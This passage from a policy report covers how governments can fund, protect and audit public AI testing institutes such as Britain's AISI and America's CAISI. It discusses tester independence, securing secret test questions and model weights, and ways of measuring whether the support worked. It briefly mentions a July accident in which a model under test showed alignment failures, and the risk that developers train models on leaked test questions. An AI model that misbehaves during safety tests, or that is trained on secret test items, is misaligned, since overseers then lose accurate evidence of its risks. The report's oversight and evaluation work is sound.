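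Some safeguards cost money, and others make it harder to recruit staff or get developers to cooperate. The figures for paid leave in this table are invented. They assume that 15 testers, each earning £120,000, quit every year to join developers.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' paid leave before a tester joins a developer | Softened findings | £900,000 a year, and fewer applicants |
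| Ban on developer shares for testers and decision-makers | Personal profit from a good result | Little money, but some recruits from developers will refuse to sell |
| Paying for all model use | Dependence on free credits | About $1 million per 100,000 runs |
| Pooling developers' money under a board without donors | Donors choosing the research | Probably smaller gifts |
| Having another institute repeat one test in 20 | Lenient or careless testing | About 5% more for testing |
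| Right to publish without a developer's or minister's consent | Suppressed results | Less candour from developers, and awkward timing for ministers |

I would start with the ban on shares and the right to publish. Both cost little money, and putting them in the statute would make it hard for a later government to remove them quietly.

AISI also needs some independence from ministers, who want AI companies to invest in Britain. On 29 November, it warned Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The letter became public because Burnham chose to release it. In September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. A law can require the director to appear before Parliament and let the institute publish its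 warnings itself.

### Protecting the tools and their secrets

A testing body holds material that an attacker would want, including weapons-related questions, working cyberattacks, lists of unfixed flaws and login details for unreleased models. In December 2026, technology companies and security agencies warned of weaknesses in established cryptographic systems, and OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their own move to newer standards. An institute that tested a model able to find such weaknesses would have to protect both the model and any weaknesses it found.

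Poor security also gives other governments an excuse to refuse access. A US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received new models. A recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has made the country's case for access harder to make. Burnham said AI tools had probably helped to carry it out. The government has ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. A testing body should not store a developer's model weights until it has passed an equivalent check.

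If a test runs on the developer's computers, the model's weights stay there, but the developer can record the secret questions and train its next model on them. Running the test on the institute's computers protects the questions but puts the weights at risk. For most tests, I would use the developer's computers, forbid the developer by law from keeping the questions, and have inspectors check its logs. The institute can run its few most sensitive tests in a sealed facility that neither side can open alone. This is slower and costs more, so it makes sense only if a leaked question could help someone build a weapon.

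The tools can also put outsiders at risk without any theft, as they did in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) July accident. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI and Anthropic analysed the model's behaviour separately, which lets outsiders compare the tester's explanation with the developer's. A law could require separate analyses after every serious accident in a public test. It should also require the testing body to tell a developer within 24 hours if it loses the developer's model or a secret, the same deadline that the British bill would set for essential services to report a serious attack.

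## Judging whether the support worked

A testing body with enough money, access and legal power can still achieve very little. To judge whether the support worked, an auditor or legislator can check whether the body spent the money, whether it delivered the tools, whether anyone besides their builders uses them, and whether the results changed anyone's decision.

### Four levels of evidence

A small British contract shows how the levels differ. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AISI, agreed to pay £348,959 for methods of identifying and monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure. The contract ran from 5 January to 6 July 2026, and the methods were meant to help departments and regulators prepare for those risks (DSIT, 2026).

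| Level | Question about the contract | Where to look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | Did DSIT pay the contractor, and for this work? | Invoices and accounts | Full spending on the wrong thing |
| Tools delivered | Did the contractor hand over a method that works? | A trial on a case with a known answer | A long report that nobody could apply |
| Tools used by outsiders | Does a regulator use the method without the contractor's help? | Interviews and usage records | Downloads and one-off trials |
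| Decisions changed | Did a regulator or power company do something different because of it? | Dated letters, minutes and orders | Decisions that officials had already made |

The evidence gets harder to collect and more valuable further down the table.

A government should write down what it expects at each level before it spends anything. Britain started its £1.9 billion National Cyber Security Programme in 2016 without a business case. Auditors later found that the Cabinet Office had no real idea how much money it needed to meet its goals, according to ITPro's *NAO slams mismanaged national cyber security programme*. The dispute over CAISI's budget has a similar weakness, because it is mostly about how much to spend.

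Auditors should also be careful with averages such as the cost per model tested, because a legislature that rewards a testing body for cheap tests gives it a reason to run weak ones. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

### Why official reports stop at delivery

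Most official reports cover only spending and delivery. An agency can count its own staff and publications when it writes its annual report, but it has to ask outsiders to learn who uses its tools. This is difficult when the tools are free software, because people who download it rarely give their names.

Kendall (2025), as science secretary, told a Commons committee that the results of science and technology spending are often indirect and can take years or decades to appear. This is a good reason to be patient with research into how models work, but a weaker one for being patient with model tests, because a developer or minister can act on a test result within days.

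Secrecy makes decisions especially hard to trace. In January 2026, an MP asked which developers had let AISI test their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Ministers also have little reason to disclose which warnings they ignored.

### What would have happened anyway

Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency gives £500,000 to each of 20 teams to build safety tools, and two years later 14 of the tools have outside users. The agency has spent about £714,000 per tool in use. It then checks the 20 applicants it ranked just below the cut-off and finds that eight of them built their tools without the grant and attracted users. By that comparison, the grants added about six tools in use, at about £1.67 million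 each.

Applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off are usually much alike, so the grant is probably the main reason for any later difference between them. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if officials move the cut-off to include a favourite. It also measures only the grant's effect on borderline applicants, who may need the money more or less than the best ones.

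The best-known study of this kind, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), used the US Department of Energy's rankings of small firms that applied for its grants. In a report on the same programme, Howell (2019) reports that the data run from 1995 to 2013 and cover two areas, one being fossil energy and the other renewable energy and efficiency. First-stage grants in recent years were $150,000 each.

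A first-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports a rise from 10% to 19%. The grants also increased patents and revenue, and they helped most where firms were short of cash. The larger second-stage grants had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by citations. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of the research, adds that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and that these tended to be the stronger firms.

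Howell concludes that the money mattered more than the prestige of winning. Santoleri et al. tested this directly in Europe, where some applicants received a "quality stamp" without funding. The grants had sizable effects on firms, but the stamps alone did not improve firms' performance. So a government that interprets "the state supports" as a public endorsement will probably do little for the firms that build the tools.

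Cohen et al. (2026), in an overview of the evidence on American small-business research grants, find that the Energy Department's awards also stimulate innovation at other firms. This benefits the public, but if rejected applicants learn from the winners, comparing the two groups will understate what the grants achieved.

British ministers instead compare supported firms with similar unsupported ones. According to Kendall, employment grows by 21% and turnover by 23%, relative to the unsupported firms, in the six years after a firm's first research grant. If the unsupported firms never applied for a grant, part of the difference may be due to existing growth plans, since firms that seek grants are often already planning to grow.

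### What carries over to safety tools

Howell's design can also be used to evaluate safety grants, but most of its outcome measures are unsuitable. Venture capital and revenue are reasonable measures for a company that sells audit software, but an incident register has no price and may never attract an investor, however many accidents it prevents. The funder could instead count the outside organisations that still use a tool after a year, or plant known faults and record how many the tool finds.

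Where the government is the main customer, its own purchases are a useful measure of whether support worked. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues) compares two kinds of US Air Force competition: conventional ones, in which the Air Force specified what it wanted, and open ones, in which firms suggested ideas. Winning an open competition led to more defence contracts outside the grant programme, which was the study's measure of adoption. A safety funder could likewise name the danger and let applicants propose the method.

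The number of applicants is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 19% at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs this many applicants in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² = 7.85 × 0.244 / 0.0081 ≈ 236

A regression discontinuity needs more applicants, because many of them are far from the funding cutoff. Britain's Alignment Project began with only 60 projects. With 30 applicants on each side, a funder could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 40%. Even in the invented example, where the grants seemed to add six tools, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no added tools to about 12.

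Small programmes can pool several years of results, or draw lots among applicants with nearly equal scores. Either way, the funder has to keep every applicant's score and get permission to contact the rejected ones later. I would put both requirements in the law, since nobody can recover the scores once the funder deletes them.

A public institute has no rejected applicants to compare it with, so the auditor can instead check the institute's findings against the developer's own records. If an institute reports 40 faults in a model and the developer had already logged 25 of them, the institute's work added at most 15, because the developer might have found some of those later anyway.

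### AISI's record

The annual report from DSIT (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, is the main official account of AISI's performance, but it gives little detail on the institute's spending. The £240 million it mentions is part of the research budget for the four years from 2026–27, after the period under review. The report's table of main spending areas has a line for the Meteorological Office but none for AISI, so a reader cannot tell whether the institute spent its 2025–26 budget.

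The annual report gives better evidence of what AISI delivered. AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, employed over 100 technical staff and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the number of models is probably a running total, because Narayan had already said "over 30 models" in October 2025, counting from AISI's creation in November 2023. The report therefore does not show how many models AISI tested that year.

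Counts of vulnerabilities are even harder to interpret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens, while Narayan told Parliament in June 2026 that one large study of AI agents had identified tens of thousands. Both can be true, because the total depends on what the testers count as a separate vulnerability. An auditor would want to know how many were serious and how many the developers fixed.

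In October 2025, the Paris firm SaferAI won a contract worth about £63,500 to review how AISI assesses risk, according to the award notice from DSIT (2025). The review described in the notice would give AISI's methods some outside scrutiny, but it would not show whether the assessments changed anything.

AISI does best on outside use, because evaluators in several countries run their tests on Inspect. The annual report calls Inspect "an international reference point" but gives no number of users.

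The evidence on whether AISI's work informs government decisions is mixed. This is a fair test, since Narayan described the institute's role as building evidence for that purpose. Its findings do reach ministers. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs in September that, by AISI's measurements, the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. In a letter of 29 November, AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The Prime Minister read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to Byrne's transcript.

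But a government can quote a finding without acting on it. The letter probably did not cause Burnham's proposal for the four international guardrails, because he made the proposal on the day he read out the letter, and governments usually take longer than a day to prepare one. An auditor with access to the drafts of the proposal could check whether the letter changed anything in them.

Critics can also point to harm that AISI did not stop. According to Hansard, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. AISI could not have blocked the release. To decide whether it still failed, an auditor would need to know whether it had access to the model, whether it tested for such images, and whom it warned.

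DSIT's own indicators do not measure AISI's effect. The only indicator for its goal of "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who say they recently came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share fell from 68% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, and would probably have fallen as much without AISI. In the letter, Kendall promised evaluations of the Online Safety Act and the cyber security bill but named no measure for AISI. By contrast, Narayan (2026) said in *Sovereign AI Fund* that the government would evaluate its fund for British AI companies against the fund's strategic objectives.

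I know of no published value-for-money study of AISI, and no estimate of how much its funding achieved that would not have happened anyway. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, could produce both. It has already examined other research spending by the same department. Its report *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) found that only 58% of projects in one fund reported no major issues threatening their agreed outcomes.

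From the public evidence, I think AISI has succeeded in building tools that others use, but there is not yet proof that it has changed decisions. The government could fill much of this gap in the evidence by keeping a dated list of serious findings, recording who received each one and what they did about it. It could publish the totals and show the NAO the details in confidence, so that nobody would have to comment publicly on a particular model.

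### A clause with no sum

Article 58 of China's Model Law promises state support for oversight tools without naming an amount. China never enacted the Model Law, so nobody has spent money under it. If China had enacted it unchanged, an auditor examining it three years later would find no amount in the article to compare with actual spending.

The auditor could not find an underspend, because there was no budget, but could still add up what ministries spent on the listed tools before and after the law. Suppose spending on the tools rose from 3 million to 9 million yuan, while spending on other AI research rose from 100 million to 250 million. If spending on the tools had grown at the same rate as the rest, it would have reached 7.5 million. The clause might explain the other 1.5 million yuan, but a serious accident in the same period could explain it equally well.

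The auditor could easily find out whether a monitoring tool exists and which regulators use it, but would find it hard to show that either resulted from the clause. A company may have built the tool only because another article required it to keep logs.

A clause like this works mainly by giving ministries something to cite, so the best evidence would come from officials' decisions. The auditor could search for subsidy rules and calls for proposals that mention Article 58. If no ministry has cited it in three years, the clause has probably achieved nothing.

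The same method would work for Article 20 of China's Cybersecurity Law. I know of no evaluation of that article. A legislature that cannot agree on a funding amount can still make such a clause much easier to judge by requiring each ministry to publish its annual spending on the listed tools, even if it spent nothing.

### Early signs of failure

A legislator does not have to wait for a full evaluation to spot trouble. Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation:

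| Sign | What to ask for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unspent money | The reason for each large underspend | A tax refund or an accounting change |
| A tool with one user | Names of outside organisations that used it this year | The tool is new, or is a secret weapons test |
| A test that every model passes or none does | Results for the last five models | Testers keep an easy test for weaker models, or a hard one for future models |
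| A finding that never reached a decision-maker | The date, recipient and reply for each serious finding | The developer fixed the fault immediately |

DSIT spent £862.5 million, or 5%, less than its budget in 2025–26. Some of this underspend was harmless because it came from tax and accounting adjustments. The £21.3 million that its AI group did not spend on a supercomputer is more worrying, because the National Audit Office's *UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags* found that progress on a new national supercomputer had been too slow.

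Pass rates are a quick check on whether a test is still useful. In the item response model that CAISI uses, the information a task gives about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time, so testers need roughly five of the easier tasks to learn as much as from one of the harder ones. DIGIT reports that models' success rate on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. By this measure, the tasks became about three times as informative, but they will become less informative as models improve further.

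A finding can also reach the right people and lead to no action. MPs expressed "major concern" about AISI's access to models in May 2024, according to Research Professional News, and another committee raised the same gap in access in November 2026. After two such reports, a legislator should ask ministers for a decision rather than a third report.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

Agencies tend to postpone collecting evidence on use and decisions unless a review date sets a deadline. An expiry clause gives them a further reason to collect it, because the programme may end without it.

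The expiry date has to leave enough time for results. Suppose a law takes effect in January 2027 and expires after three years, as the CAISI section of the American discussion draft would. If the agency awards its first two-year grants in autumn 2027, the teams finish in autumn 2029, and Congress has to vote on renewal a few months later. Congress could then judge how the money was spent and whether the teams delivered, but hardly anyone outside the teams would have used the tools. The five-year term in H.R. 9363 would allow about two years of outside use.

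For a permanent institute or register, I would limit expiry to individual tools, with wording such as:

> Funding for a tool ends three years after its first release unless the Office shows that at least two organisations other than its builders use it, or that its results have changed a decision by a developer or public authority. The Office may show this evidence to the state auditor in confidence.

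It would be unfair to require two users for a secret weapons test, so a changed decision also counts as success. An early-warning procedure may go three years without a real emergency, so the law should let the Office judge it by the results of unannounced drills instead.
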